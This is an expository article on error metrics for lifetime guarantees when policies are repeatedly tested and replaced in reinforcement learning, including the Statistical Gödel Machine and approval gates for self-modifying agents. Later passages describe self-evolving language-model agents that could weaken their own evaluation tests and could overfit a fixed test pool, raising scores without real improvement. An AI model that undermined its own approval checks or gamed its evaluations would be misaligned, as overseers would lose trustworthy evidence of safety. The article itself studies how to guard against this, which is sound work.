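# Familywise error or expected number of unsafe deployments: which error a lifetime guarantee for repeated policy improvement should control

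## How a policy is tested and replaced, again and again

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns from the rewards its actions bring. A *policy* is the rule the system uses to decide what to do, such as which advertisement to show a visitor, how much insulin to give a patient, or when to change lanes. Many such systems collect data after deployment, and a learning algorithm uses the data to produce a new policy that replaces the old one. The new policy is often better, but not always. Where a bad policy could cost money or hurt somebody, the operator can run a statistical safety test before each replacement.

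The policy in use at the time of a test is the *incumbent*, and the proposed replacement is the *candidate*. Because the test uses a limited sample of data, it will occasionally make an *unsafe approval*, passing a candidate that fails the stated safety requirement. The operator can limit the probability of an unsafe approval in any one test to a chosen *test level*, say 5 percent, but a system that updates every week runs 52 tests a year, and any of them could produce one. A guarantee for the system's whole life therefore has to limit errors across all the tests. It could limit the probability of at least one unsafe approval (the familywise error rate), the expected number of unsafe approvals, or the expected share of approvals that are unsafe (the false discovery rate).

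### One round

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gave the loop a form that later work has largely kept. The user picks a performance floor ρ− and an error probability δ. The performance ρ(π) of a policy π is its average return. The return is the total discounted reward from one run of the system (one *trajectory*), rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A round then goes as follows.

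1. Run the incumbent and record its trajectories, including the probability with which it chose each action.
2. Put one fifth of the trajectories into a training set and the rest into a test set.
3. Search for a single candidate, using the training set only.
4. From the test set, compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance: a number that exceeds the true performance with probability at most δ.
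5. If the bound is at or above ρ−, approve the candidate. Otherwise report "No Solution Found" and keep the incumbent.

Nobody has run the candidate at this point, so step 4 uses *importance sampling* to judge it from the incumbent's trajectories. This method multiplies each recorded return by the probability that the candidate would have taken the recorded actions, divided by the probability that the incumbent took them. If the candidate is twice as likely to take those actions, the return counts double. The reweighted returns average out to the candidate's true performance, provided that the incumbent had some chance of taking every action the candidate might take. They can also vary widely, so a tight bound requires a lot of data.

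The split in step 2 keeps the search for a candidate policy from raising the test's error rate. Suppose the algorithm instead tested two unsafe policies on all the data and returned whichever one passed. Each test errs with probability up to δ, so the probability that at least one errs can be as high as 2δ, and a real search compares far more than two policies. In his doctoral thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) likens this to forming a scientific hypothesis from a set of data and then testing it on the same data. With the split, the algorithm uses the test set on only one candidate, no matter how many policies it compared during the search.

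The guarantee for the round is then:

Pr(the round returns a policy with ρ(π) < ρ−) ≤ δ.

This guarantee does not require the algorithm to improve the policy, or even to change it. An algorithm that always reported "No Solution Found" would satisfy it. For this reason, Thomas renamed the method "safe policy improvement" in the thesis. The guarantee also does not mean that an approved policy is safe with probability 95 percent. If nearly all candidates are unsafe, nearly all approvals may be unsafe too, even though at least 95 percent of rounds end without an unsafe approval.

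The guarantee also depends on how the operator computes the bound. Thomas and colleagues compared three methods. A concentration inequality, which assumes nothing about the shape of the data's distribution, made no errors in 100,000 trials on a skewed test distribution, although the allowed error rate was 5 percent. Being this cautious requires more data. On Mountain Car, a standard simulated control problem, the basic version of the algorithm needed 900 trajectories to produce an improvement with this bound. A t-test and a bootstrap (which resamples the data to estimate how much the average could vary) need fewer, but their error rates can exceed δ, and Thomas and colleagues call them only "semi-safe".

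All three assume that the future resembles the past. In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) simulated a recommender system whose users' tastes drift. A test that ignored the drift, with a nominal error rate of 5 percent, broke the safety requirement between 11.9 and 19.8 percent of the time when there was any drift, and most often when the drift was slowest. Their method, which forecasts each policy's performance from its trend, broke it between 4.7 and 6.6 percent of the time with the same split of the data.

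### The approval rule: p-values and e-values

In statistical terms, step 5 is a hypothesis test. The hypothesis being tested is that the candidate is unsafe, so approving the candidate means rejecting the hypothesis, and approving an unsafe candidate is a false rejection. Most procedures for controlling error over many tests take one number from each test, and two kinds of number are common.

A *p-value* is a number p between 0 and 1, computed from the test data so that, if the candidate is unsafe, the probability that p ≤ α is at most α for every level α. So the rule "approve when p ≤ 0.05" approves an unsafe candidate at most 5 percent of the time. The lower-bound test is in effect such a rule, where p is the smallest δ at which the bound would still clear the floor.

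An *e-value* is a nonnegative number whose mean is at most 1 if the candidate is unsafe. Large values count against the hypothesis. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with mean at most 1 reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so the matching rule at the 5 percent level is "approve when e ≥ 20". One can build an e-value for the policy test by multiplying together, over the test trajectories, the factors

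1 + λ(Xᵢ − ρ−),

where Xᵢ is the reweighted return of trajectory i and λ is a number between 0 and 1/ρ−, fixed in advance. No factor can be negative, and if the candidate's performance is below the floor, each has a mean below 1. It works like a bet against the candidate's being unsafe, at odds that are fair or worse. With a floor of 0.5 and λ = 1, a reweighted return of 0.9 multiplies the stake by 1.4, and nine of them in a row take it from 1 to about 20.7, enough for approval.

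With an e-value built as a product like this one, the operator can check after every trajectory and approve the candidate as soon as the product reaches 20, and the chance that an unsafe candidate *ever* reaches 20 is still at most 5 percent. Checking an ordinary p-value repeatedly in this way raises the error rate. When the sample size is fixed, however, an e-value usually has less power than a p-value, meaning a lower chance of approving a safe candidate.

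### Many rounds

Thomas and colleagues also put the round inside a loop called Daedalus. It keeps a list of approved policies, runs the one it predicts to be best, adds the new trajectories to the training and test sets, and repeats the round. The guarantee applies to each round separately, so at round 100 the chance of approving an unsafe policy in that round is at most 5 percent.

The history is another matter. If 100 candidates are all unsafe, and the tests are independent and each errs 5 percent of the time, then the probability of at least one unsafe approval is

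1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994.

The chance of at least one unsafe approval is 40 percent after 10 tests and 93 percent after a year of weekly tests. The expected number of unsafe approvals in 100 tests is 5.

Independence between rounds is a simplifying assumption that fails in a real loop, because successive candidates come from overlapping training data. Without it, the general bound on the probability of at least one unsafe approval in k rounds is kδ, capped at 1. At the 5 percent level, this bound reaches 1 at the twentieth round and is uninformative from then on. The 2015 paper printed "2δ" instead of kδ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this and left open whether the smaller bound 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ holds for Daedalus. If each test errs exactly 5 percent of the time, the true probability can lie anywhere from 5 percent, when all the errors occur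 together, up to the general bound, when no two errors coincide.

The 99.4 percent figure also overstates the risk because a decent search will propose many safe candidates, and approving those is not an error, and because a cautious bound errs less often than its nominal level. Thomas and colleagues saw no errors in two of their three test domains and an error rate below 0.6 percent in the third. But an operator rarely knows in advance how many candidates will be unsafe, and even an error rate of 0.6 percent per test gives a 45 percent chance of at least one error over 100 independent tests of unsafe candidates.

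Each test should use data that played no part in choosing the candidate, so Daedalus empties its test set after every approval. Its inventors nevertheless recommend a variant that keeps the old test data, because more data tightens the bounds and they expect the bias from reuse to be small. Chandak and colleagues reuse test data for the same reason. In both cases, the 5 percent that goes into the lifetime sum is therefore approximate.

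### Unsafe compared with what?

So far "unsafe" has meant "below a fixed floor". A fixed floor is one of three reference points in the literature, and the choice among them changes which approvals count as errors.

With a *fixed floor*, the performance requirement does not change. Thomas and colleagues set theirs at the estimated performance of the initial policy, which suits an operator who mainly wants assurance that automation will not make things worse than before. But a fixed floor does not protect later gains. If the floor is 0.6 and the incumbent has reached 0.9, a candidate at 0.65 still counts as safe. The user may raise the floor as policies improve, but the requirement is then no longer fixed.

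The second reference point is the *incumbent*, the policy currently deployed. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) use it in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, an account of recommender systems at Adobe, where they write that an operator should never deploy a policy with a worse long-term value than the previous one. This rule protects gains as long as the tests make no mistakes. If a test wrongly accepts a worse policy, that policy becomes the incumbent, and the next candidate only has to match its lower value.

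The bar can also sink without any mistakes. Many tests tolerate a small loss, because demanding strict improvement on every measure would block useful changes. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating. There, an update is acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and no worse on any other by more than a set allowance, the *non-inferiority margin*. The measures might be sensitivity (the share of sick patients whom the software flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients whom it clears). Each such update is reasonable on its own, but when each is judged against the last, performance can decline steadily over many updates. The drug-trial literature calls this *bio-creep*.

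In a made-up example, the margin is 5 percentage points and the software starts at 90 percent on both measures. Each update lowers one measure by 4 points and raises the other by 1, and the measure that falls alternates from one update to the next.

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Against the incumbent | Against a fixed floor of 85% on both | Against every earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
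| Original | 90 | 90 | – | – | – |
| Update 1 | 86 | 91 | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| Update 2 | 87 | 87 | acceptable | acceptable | error |
| Update 3 | 83 | 88 | acceptable | error | error |
| Update 4 | 84 | 84 | acceptable | error | error |

The same four approvals contain no errors, two errors or three, depending on the reference point. After ten updates the software would be at 75 percent on both measures, but there would still be no errors under a lifetime guarantee defined against the incumbent. Choosing a different error metric cannot fix this, because every metric would be zero.

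Hence the third reference point, *every policy approved before*. Feng and colleagues call an approval bad if the new version is unacceptable relative to any earlier approved version, which catches the decline at Update 2. Comparing each candidate with a growing list of predecessors looks as if it should use up the error allowance quickly, but it need not. Their procedure tests the candidate against the oldest version first and moves on to the next only if it passes, running every comparison at the full test level. A wrong approval requires the candidate to pass at least one comparison that it ought to fail, and that happens with probability no greater than the test level. What the longer list does cost is power. (If performance is a single number and the test tolerates no loss, the list is unnecessary: a policy that truly beats an incumbent that truly beat its predecessor beats them both.)

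### A driving planner that repeats the test

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, apply the loop to a simulated self-driving car. Their planner collects 39 trajectories per round and uses a third for training and two thirds for testing. It computes a bootstrap lower bound on the candidate's performance, by default at 90 percent confidence, and replaces the current policy if the bound exceeds that policy's estimated performance. A rule-based driver also serves as a fixed reference, taking over in daily cruising whenever the learned policy's return falls below its own.

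In the simulations, the planner's performance rose steadily, while the performance of a planner trained without a safety test, using the common reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, went up and down. The first planner's final return was 44.7 percent higher than the PPO planner's when a truck cut in suddenly and 108.2 percent higher when the car in front braked hard. Hu and colleagues describe the steady rise as "monotonic performance enhancement" and conclude that each newly learned policy "always surpasses" the previous ones.

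That is a claim about the planner's whole life, but the paper gives only a 90 percent test at each update and no lifetime error bound. Ten independent tests at that level, all of candidates worse than the incumbent, would approve at least one of them with probability 65 percent. Each test is also somewhat less strict than 90 percent, because the bootstrap is approximate and the incumbent's performance is a plain estimate with no allowance for error. Chandak and colleagues instead require the candidate's lower bound to beat the incumbent's upper bound, and give each bound half of the error allowance. The planner empties its test set only after an approval, so successive rejected candidates are tested on much of the same data. The requirement also covers only the total return, and early in training the scores for comfort and risk fell while the planner prioritized speed.

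The smooth curves are real results, but they come from simulated scenarios and cannot replace a bound. The paper's comparison of confidence levels is more informative. Raising the level from 70 to 80 to 90 percent gave steadier improvement and fewer policy updates, because the planner had to gather more data before a candidate could pass. A lifetime guarantee would push the individual tests to still higher confidence levels.

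## Four ways to count unsafe approvals

Suppose that an operator tests a stream of 100 candidates over the life of a system, and that 40 of them are unsafe and 60 are safe. The tests are independent. Each approves an unsafe candidate with probability 5 percent and a safe candidate with probability 80 percent. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, sorted the results of a series of tests into a table of four outcomes. For this stream, the average numbers are:

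| | Not approved | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe candidates | 38 | V = 2 | 40 |
| Safe candidates | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | R = 50 | 100 |

V is the number of unsafe approvals and R is the total number of approvals. The operator can count R but does not know V when making the decisions. No useful test can put a firm limit on the unsafe share of approvals in every stream. As Benjamini and Hochberg note, if all the candidates are unsafe, one approval makes the share 100 percent. So a guarantee has to limit a probability or an average over all the ways the stream could have turned out.

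### The definitions

*A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates* (Rosenblatt, 2013) shows that the common metrics have the same form. Each one computes a penalty for a finished stream from V and R, then averages that penalty over possible streams.

| Metric | Penalty for one stream | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familywise error rate (FWER) | 1 if there is any unsafe approval, otherwise 0 | P(V ≥ 1) | 87% |
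| Expected number of unsafe approvals | the number of unsafe approvals | E[V] | 2 |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | the unsafe share of approvals, or 0 if there are none | E[V / max(R, 1)] | 4% |
| False discovery exceedance, with a limit of 10% | 1 if the unsafe share is 10% or more, otherwise 0 | P(V / max(R, 1) ≥ 0.1) | 2% |

The expected number of unsafe approvals is 40 × 0.05 = 2, or 4 percent of the 50 approvals. The probability of at least one unsafe approval is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent. An operator could truthfully report either that about 96 percent of approvals are safe on average or that at least one unsafe approval is very likely.

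The exceedance is useful because the FDR is an average across streams. An FDR of 5 percent could mean that about 5 percent of approvals are unsafe in every stream, or that all approvals are unsafe in one stream out of 20 and none are in the rest. An operator who runs one system sees only one stream, and may want to know how likely that stream is to have too high a share of unsafe approvals.

The exceedance also depends on when the share is measured. The 2 percent in the table refers to the share at the end of the stream. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022), a review of methods for hypotheses that arrive one at a time, defines it more strictly, as the probability that the running share has reached the limit at any point so far. One unsafe approval among the first ten brings the running share to 10 percent. If safe and unsafe candidates arrive in random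 order, the chance of that alone is about a third.

A variant of the FDR, the *marginal false discovery rate* (mFDR), is the ratio of two averages, E[V]/E[R]. In the example it is 2/50, again 4 percent. No procedure can control it in this form, because if every candidate is unsafe, V equals R and the ratio is 1, however strict the tests are. Benjamini and Hochberg mention adding 1 to the denominator to fix this, but find it "somewhat artificial". Javanmard and Montanari (2018), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, add an adjustable constant, while Robertson and colleagues replace the denominator with E[max(R, 1)].

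People use the mFDR mainly because it makes proofs easier. Robertson and colleagues recommend the FDR as the default and the mFDR where nobody can prove that a procedure controls the FDR. The two are often close but can differ greatly when the number of approvals varies a lot. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a bad year, with one approval, which is unsafe, or a good year, with 99 approvals, all safe. The FDR is 50 percent, because the unsafe share of approvals is 100 percent in a bad year and zero in a good one. The mFDR is the expected number of unsafe approvals, 0.5, divided by the expected number of approvals, 50, which is 1 percent.

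### How the metrics bound one another

The main inequalities follow from comparing the penalties in a single stream. If there are no unsafe approvals, all of the penalties are 0. If there is at least one, the unsafe share is at most 1, because the unsafe approvals are among the approvals, and V is at least 1. So in every stream

V / max(R, 1) ≤ 1{V ≥ 1} ≤ V,

where the middle term equals 1 if there is any unsafe approval and 0 otherwise. Taking averages preserves the order:

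FDR ≤ FWER ≤ E[V].

This argument holds whether or not the tests are independent and however the candidates arise. A procedure that keeps the expected number of unsafe approvals at or below 0.05 also keeps the FWER and the FDR at or below 5 percent. The reverse does not hold. In the example, the FDR is 4 percent, but the FWER is 87 percent and the expected number of unsafe approvals is 2.

When every candidate is unsafe, the FDR equals the FWER. Every approval is then unsafe (V = R), so the unsafe share is 1 if there are any approvals and 0 if there are none, which is the penalty that defines the FWER. Safe approvals make the two metrics differ because they lower the unsafe share without changing the FWER.

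The other metrics fit around this chain:

- The exceedance at the end of the stream is at most the FWER, since the share cannot reach a positive limit without an unsafe approval. If the rule is instead that the share must not go above zero, the exceedance is the FWER.
- By Markov's inequality, the exceedance is also at most the FDR divided by the limit. In the example this gives 4/10, or 40 percent, far above the true 2 percent, so an FDR guarantee on its own says little about how often the share is bad.
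- The same inequality gives P(V ≥ k) ≤ E[V]/k. With an expected number of 0.05, the probability of ten or more unsafe approvals is at most 0.5 percent. An FWER of 5 percent gives no such protection, because the metric treats ten unsafe approvals the same as one.
- The mFDR is at most E[V], because its corrected denominator is at least 1. It can be larger than the FWER, though, if errors come in clusters.

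### Weak and strong control

A procedure has *weak* control of the FWER if it keeps the FWER below the chosen level when every candidate is unsafe. It has *strong* control if it does so for any mixture of safe and unsafe candidates.

Weak control is not enough, because the all-unsafe case is not always the hardest one. Suppose a rule tests the first candidate at the 5 percent level. If that candidate fails, the rule approves nothing for the rest of the system's life, and if it passes, the rule approves every later candidate without a test. When all 100 candidates are unsafe, the probability of any unsafe approval is 5 percent, so the rule has weak control. But if the first candidate is safe and the 40 unsafe ones are among the other 99, the rule approves all 40 with probability 80 percent.

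Nobody would propose this rule, but respectable procedures can also have only weak control of the FWER. Any procedure that controls the FDR has weak control of the FWER, because the two are equal when every candidate is unsafe. Benjamini and Hochberg's FDR procedure is an example. They report that its FWER can exceed the nominal level for some mixtures of safe and unsafe candidates.

Rosenblatt treats weak control as a minimum requirement. Weak control is of little use for a system that keeps improving its policy, because it covers only the case where the learning algorithm never produces a safe candidate, and an operator who believed this was the case would stop updating. A lifetime guarantee on the FWER requires strong control.

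A procedure controls the FDR only if it keeps the FDR within the chosen limit for every mixture of safe and unsafe candidates. Testing every candidate at the 5 percent level does not do this. The FDR was about 4 percent in the example because of the 40/60 mixture, but it would be 99.4 percent if all 100 candidates were unsafe.

### One budget limits both the probability and the expected number

The simplest way to get strong control is to divide an error budget among the tests. Let the budget be α, and let test i have level αᵢ, with all the levels adding up to no more than α. Each unsafe candidate adds its probability of approval to the expected number, and each safe candidate adds nothing. So

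E[V] = Σ P(candidate i is approved) ≤ Σ αᵢ ≤ α,

where the first two sums run over the unsafe candidates only. Since FWER ≤ E[V], the FWER is at most α as well.

Textbooks usually present this as the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Here that sum is E[V]. Tian and Ramdas (2020), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, explain that dividing the budget controls the FWER because it controls the expected number, which is a stricter requirement. An operator who divides a budget this way to limit the chance of any unsafe approval therefore also limits the expected number of unsafe approvals.

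Dividing a 5 percent budget equally among the 100 tests in the example gives each test a level of 0.0005. The expected number of unsafe approvals falls from 2 to 40 × 0.0005 = 0.02, and the FWER falls from 87 percent to about 2 percent, though with the same data the stricter tests also approve fewer safe candidates. Both figures are below the 5 percent budget because 60 of the 100 shares went to safe candidates, which cannot produce an unsafe approval. *Control of the mean number of false discoveries* (Gordon, Glazko and colleagues, 2007) gives the general formula for an equal division: the expected number is at most the budget times the proportion of hypotheses that are true, which here means the proportion of candidates that are unsafe. Tian and Ramdas give another reason the error can fall below the budget, which is that many tests err less often than their nominal level.

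The calculation above treats the candidates and the levels as fixed in advance. In a real loop both depend on what has happened so far, because an approved policy collects the data from which the next candidate comes. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, prove the result for this case. They study systems that modify themselves, and their theorem needs three conditions:

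1. Given everything that happened before test k, the test approves an unsafe candidate with probability at most αₖ.
2. The operator sets αₖ before seeing the data for test k.
3. The levels add up to no more than the budget in every possible history, including histories with many failed tests.

Under these conditions, the probability of ever making an unsafe approval is at most the budget, for any mixture of candidates and even if the tests are not independent. Wu and colleagues state the theorem only for this probability, but the sum in their proof is the expected number of unsafe approvals, so the same budget limits that number too.

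The first condition is the hard one to meet in practice. Reusing test data, as Thomas and colleagues recommended, can violate it, and then the theorem no longer applies, no matter how carefully the operator divides the budget.

Wu and colleagues also define an error more broadly than most operators would, as approving any candidate that fails to improve on the incumbent, even one that is exactly as good. None of the metrics in this section measure how bad an unsafe policy is, so under that definition a harmless replacement counts as much as a disastrous one.

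Without further assumptions, the operator cannot raise the common level above the equal share and still guarantee an FWER of at most 5 percent. The lecture notes *Multiple Testing* give an example in which no two tests ever err together, so the error probabilities add up exactly and the FWER equals the budget. If the tests are independent, Šidák's formula allows each of 100 tests a level of 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.000513 instead of 0.0005. Tian and Ramdas found that this makes almost no difference to power. The two guarantees then differ slightly, since with 100 unsafe candidates the FWER is exactly 5 percent and the expected number of unsafe approvals is 0.0513.

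### Where the probability and the expected number part

The two metrics are linked by an identity:

E[V] = P(V ≥ 1) × (the average number of unsafe approvals in streams that have at least one).

The familywise error rate and the expected number of unsafe approvals are nearly equal unless unsafe approvals tend to occur together, which can happen because the budget is large or because the errors are related.

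For a large number of independent tests with small levels, only the size of the budget matters:

| Expected number of unsafe approvals | Probability of at least one | Average number when there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.0% | 1.01 |
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 1.27 |
| 1 | 63% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 86% | 2.31 |

The choice between the two metrics hardly matters at the levels people usually choose for a strict guarantee. Gordon and colleagues credit this observation to the statistician John Tukey, who introduced both metrics in 1953. But unlike a probability, an expected number can exceed 1, so the operator can set budgets that would make no sense as limits on the FWER.

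Gordon and colleagues worked on gene expression, where a study might test 40,000 hypotheses at once. They consider an error budget of 0.6. Limiting the FWER to 0.6 guarantees only a 40 percent chance of no errors, which is of little use. But limiting the expected number of errors to 0.6 is still strict, because it allows less than one error on average in 40,000 tests. A researcher who can tolerate two errors per study can set this second limit to 2. However, somebody has to decide how many errors are tolerable, and the answer depends on the size of the study, whereas a limit on the share can stay the same.

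Related errors can separate the metrics at any budget. In the example with tests at the 5 percent level, the expected number of unsafe approvals is 2 however the tests depend on one another. The FWER can be almost anything:

- If all 40 tests of unsafe candidates err together or not at all, the FWER is 5 percent, but when the errors happen there are 40 of them.
- If the tests are independent, the FWER is 87 percent, and a stream with any unsafe approvals has 2.3 on average.
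- If the errors are spread as evenly as possible, every stream has exactly two, and the FWER is 100 percent.

Policy tests can easily have related errors, either because their data overlap or because the operator judges every candidate with the same faulty simulator. A simulator that overrates one unsafe policy will probably overrate the next one too. When errors cluster in this way, the FWER is lower, even though the average number of unsafe approvals is unchanged.

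Correlation also makes a single stream harder to predict. Gordon and colleagues simulated comparisons of 1,255 genes, of which 125 really differed between the groups. When they gave every pair of genes a correlation of 0.4, the standard deviation of the number of rejected hypotheses was about five times as large as with independent genes. A limit on the expected number remains valid under correlation, but the actual number can be far from it.

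Clusters can also push the mFDR above the FWER. Suppose all 100 candidates are unsafe and the tests all err together, with probability 5 percent. The FWER and the FDR are both 5 percent. The expected number of unsafe approvals is 5, and the mFDR, with max(R, 1) in its denominator, is 5/5.95, or about 84 percent.

### How the unsafe share depends on the proposals

The expected number and the FWER depend on how the tests treat unsafe candidates. The unsafe share also depends on how many safe candidates pass. If a proportion π of the candidates is unsafe, the test level is α and the power is β, then the unsafe share of the expected approvals is

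πα / (πα + (1 − π)β).

With a 5 percent level, 80 percent power and 100 independent tests, the metrics change with proposal quality as follows.

| Unsafe candidates out of 100 | Expected unsafe approvals | Expected approvals | Unsafe share of expected approvals | FWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 72.5 | 0.7% | 40% |
| 40 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 87% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 42.5 | 6% | 92% |
| 95 | 4.75 | 8.75 | 54% | 99% |
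| 100 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 99.4% |

(The share in the table is the mFDR in its plain form. The FDR is slightly lower in each row, for example 52 percent instead of 54 percent with 95 unsafe candidates.)

Between the rows for 50 and 95 unsafe candidates, the expected number of unsafe approvals does not quite double, but the unsafe share becomes nine times as large, mainly because safe approvals fall from 40 to 4. Javanmard and Montanari note that the expected number of false rejections can exceed the number of hypotheses that are really false. Here, that means expecting more unsafe approvals than there are safe candidates in the stream, which happens at the 5 percent level when fewer than one candidate in 21 is safe.

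The operator does not know π but can use the number of approvals to roughly estimate what share of them are unsafe. Rosenblatt retells a story of Tukey's about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests at the 5 percent level and was pleased to find 11 significant results, until a senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Benjamini and Hochberg use the same reasoning to get a rough upper estimate of the unsafe share, which is the level times the number of tests, divided by the number of approvals. An operator with 50 approvals from 100 tests at the 5 percent level gets 5/50, or 10 percent, when the true figure is 4 percent. With 9 approvals the estimate is 56 percent, which suggests that the tests are approving about as many unsafe policies as safe ones. The estimate is least reliable when there are few approvals.

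The mixture of safe and unsafe candidates is also likely to change during a system's life, in a direction that depends on the reference point. If "unsafe" means worse than the incumbent, the target gets harder as the policy improves, so the proportion of unsafe candidates tends to rise. An operator who keeps every test at the 5 percent level could then see the unsafe share rise from 4 percent to 54 percent. If "unsafe" means below a fixed floor, improvement tends to move candidates further above the floor, and the share may fall. A budget divided by the union bound limits both the FWER and the expected number of unsafe approvals, whatever the proportion of unsafe candidates.

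## The case for bounding the chance of any unsafe approval

If a genetics study wrongly lists one gene among 50, somebody wastes a follow-up experiment, but the other 49 entries are as reliable as before. An unsafe policy can do more damage because it acts on every visitor or patient until another policy replaces it. It also collects the data used to produce the next candidates. If a treatment policy stops prescribing a drug, there will soon be no recent records of the drug's effects, and importance sampling cannot evaluate a candidate's use of actions that the incumbent never takes. And if the operator compares each candidate with the incumbent, an unsafe incumbent lowers the standard that later candidates must meet.

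Suppose the incumbent's true performance is 0.80 and a test wrongly approves a policy at 0.70. The next three candidates, at 0.73, 0.76 and 0.79, each improve on the policy they replace, so approving them is correct. One of the four approvals was an error, and the system is still worse than it was before that error.

If one error can spread, later safe approvals should not offset it the way they do in the FDR. By this persistence argument, the operator should control the FWER, the probability that an error ever happens. A bound on the FWER for the whole stream also holds at every earlier moment because, as Tian and Ramdas point out, the FWER can only rise as the stream gets longer.

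*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes an even tighter loop, in which an agent built on a language model may produce its own training data, tools and evaluations. An unsafe change could therefore weaken the test that would have caught the next one. Sengupta cautions that when an agent breaks a theorem's assumptions, the guarantee is no longer certified, but the system may still behave well.

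### The Statistical Gödel Machine theorem

Wu and colleagues built a procedure called the Statistical Gödel Machine around the persistence argument. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs for noisy learning systems, so this procedure requires a statistical test instead. Any candidate that fails to improve on the incumbent counts as unsafe.

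The September 2026 version contains the theorem from the previous section: if each test is valid given the history, and the levels αₖ are set in advance and always add up to at most δ, then the probability of ever approving an unsafe candidate is at most δ. For the proof, let Aₖ be the event that test k approves an unsafe candidate.

1. Given the history before test k, the probability of Aₖ is at most αₖ if the candidate is unsafe, and zero if it is safe.
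2. Averaging over all possible histories gives P(Aₖ) ≤ E[αₖ].
3. By the union bound, the probability that any Aₖ happens is at most Σ P(Aₖ), which is at most Σ E[αₖ].
4. The sum of the averages is the average of the sum, and the sum never exceeds δ.

None of these steps requires the tests to be independent, so a learning algorithm may choose its next candidate using all earlier results, but not the data that will be used to test that candidate.

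The corollary applies to a system whose objective stays the same. If no approval is ever unsafe, every approved change is a true improvement. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the incumbent's true performance rises at each approval and never falls.

The revision also explains how to keep each test valid without constantly collecting new test data. The operator keeps a fixed pool of test items, freezes the candidate, and only then draws items from the pool at random, with replacement. Because each test uses new random draws, it remains valid even when some items have been used before, but only for average performance on that pool. A learning algorithm that gradually adapts to the pool can keep improving its score there without getting better at anything else.

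### What the theorem leaves open

Like the single-round guarantee, the theorem does not require any progress, and a real gate can reject almost every candidate. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that edit their own *harness*, meaning the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. On a set of data-science coding problems, they generated 288 outputs, most of them usable edits. Fresh evaluations suggested that between 26 and 39 percent met the target, depending on how the agent had produced them, but only two passed validation. Cai and colleagues also construct a case in which a correct approval ends progress, because the first update improves the agent but leaves it unable to generate another acceptable update.

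The theorem also does not limit losses. The budget δ limits how often the bad histories occur, but performance could fall by any amount within them. The objective is also an average, which a candidate can raise while making a rare disaster more likely. If an update slightly improves thousands of ordinary trips but raises the chance of a fatal crash from one in a million to one in 100,000, the measured return may well go up. Approving that update would be correct by the theorem's definition, unless the objective gives crashes enough weight.

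Finally, the corollary stops applying when the objective changes. A series of updates that improved performance for last year's users may reduce it for this year's. Cai and colleagues extend their lifetime bound to a changing mix of tasks by subtracting the total change in the mix, measured as the largest shift in the probability of any set of tasks. If an agent has certified gains of 0.10 and the mix has shifted by a total of 0.12, the bound no longer guarantees any gain.

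### Why evidence must start afresh for each candidate

The pseudocode in the October 2025 version of the Statistical Gödel Machine sets a running product of evidence to 1 before the first round and carries it from each test to the next without resetting it. If the operator approves whenever this product reaches 1/δ, the procedure provides only weak control of the familywise error rate (FWER).

The procedure works when every candidate is unsafe. Each new factor has a mean of at most 1, whichever candidate it comes from, so the product does not grow on average. With δ at 5 percent, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent.

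The problem arises when one candidate is safe. In the bet from the first section, with a floor of 0.5, a return of 0.9 multiplies the stake by 1.4 and a return of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.6. A safe candidate produces eight returns of 0.9 in a row, which brings the product to 14.8, and then its test data run out. The next candidate earns 0.9 on 49 percent of its trajectories and 0.1 on the rest, so its average is 0.492 and it is unsafe. If its test starts at 14.8, a single return of 0.9 raises the product to 20.7, above the 20 needed to pass, so it has a 49 percent chance of passing on its first trajectory. If its test had started at 1, its chance of ever passing would have been at most 5 percent. And if the safe candidate had reached 20 and passed, the next one could have passed without any evidence of its own.

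The product tests the hypothesis that all the candidates so far are unsafe. Rejecting that hypothesis shows that at least one of them is safe, but not which one. *The Online Closure Principle* (2022) shows that strong FWER control requires more. Every online procedure with such control is a closed procedure, which approves a candidate only if it can reject the hypothesis "every candidate in this group is unsafe" for every group containing that candidate. One of those groups contains only the candidate itself, so the candidate's own evidence must be enough to reject the hypothesis that it is unsafe.

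Restarting the product at 1 for each candidate meets this requirement, but a lifetime guarantee also needs the shrinking levels. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), an approval test for self-modifying agents, restarts the product but does not shrink the levels. It runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same problems and approves any candidate whose product reaches 20. ZayxShawn states that this limits the error of each decision but does not bound the familywise error of the run.

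| Evidence | Product needed for approval | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Carried over between candidates | 1/δ every time | FWER at most δ only if all candidates are unsafe |
| Restarted for each candidate | 1/α every time | Each test errs with probability at most α |
| Restarted for each candidate | 1/αₖ at test k, with levels adding up to δ | FWER at most δ for any mixture |

### Budgets for an unlimited number of tests

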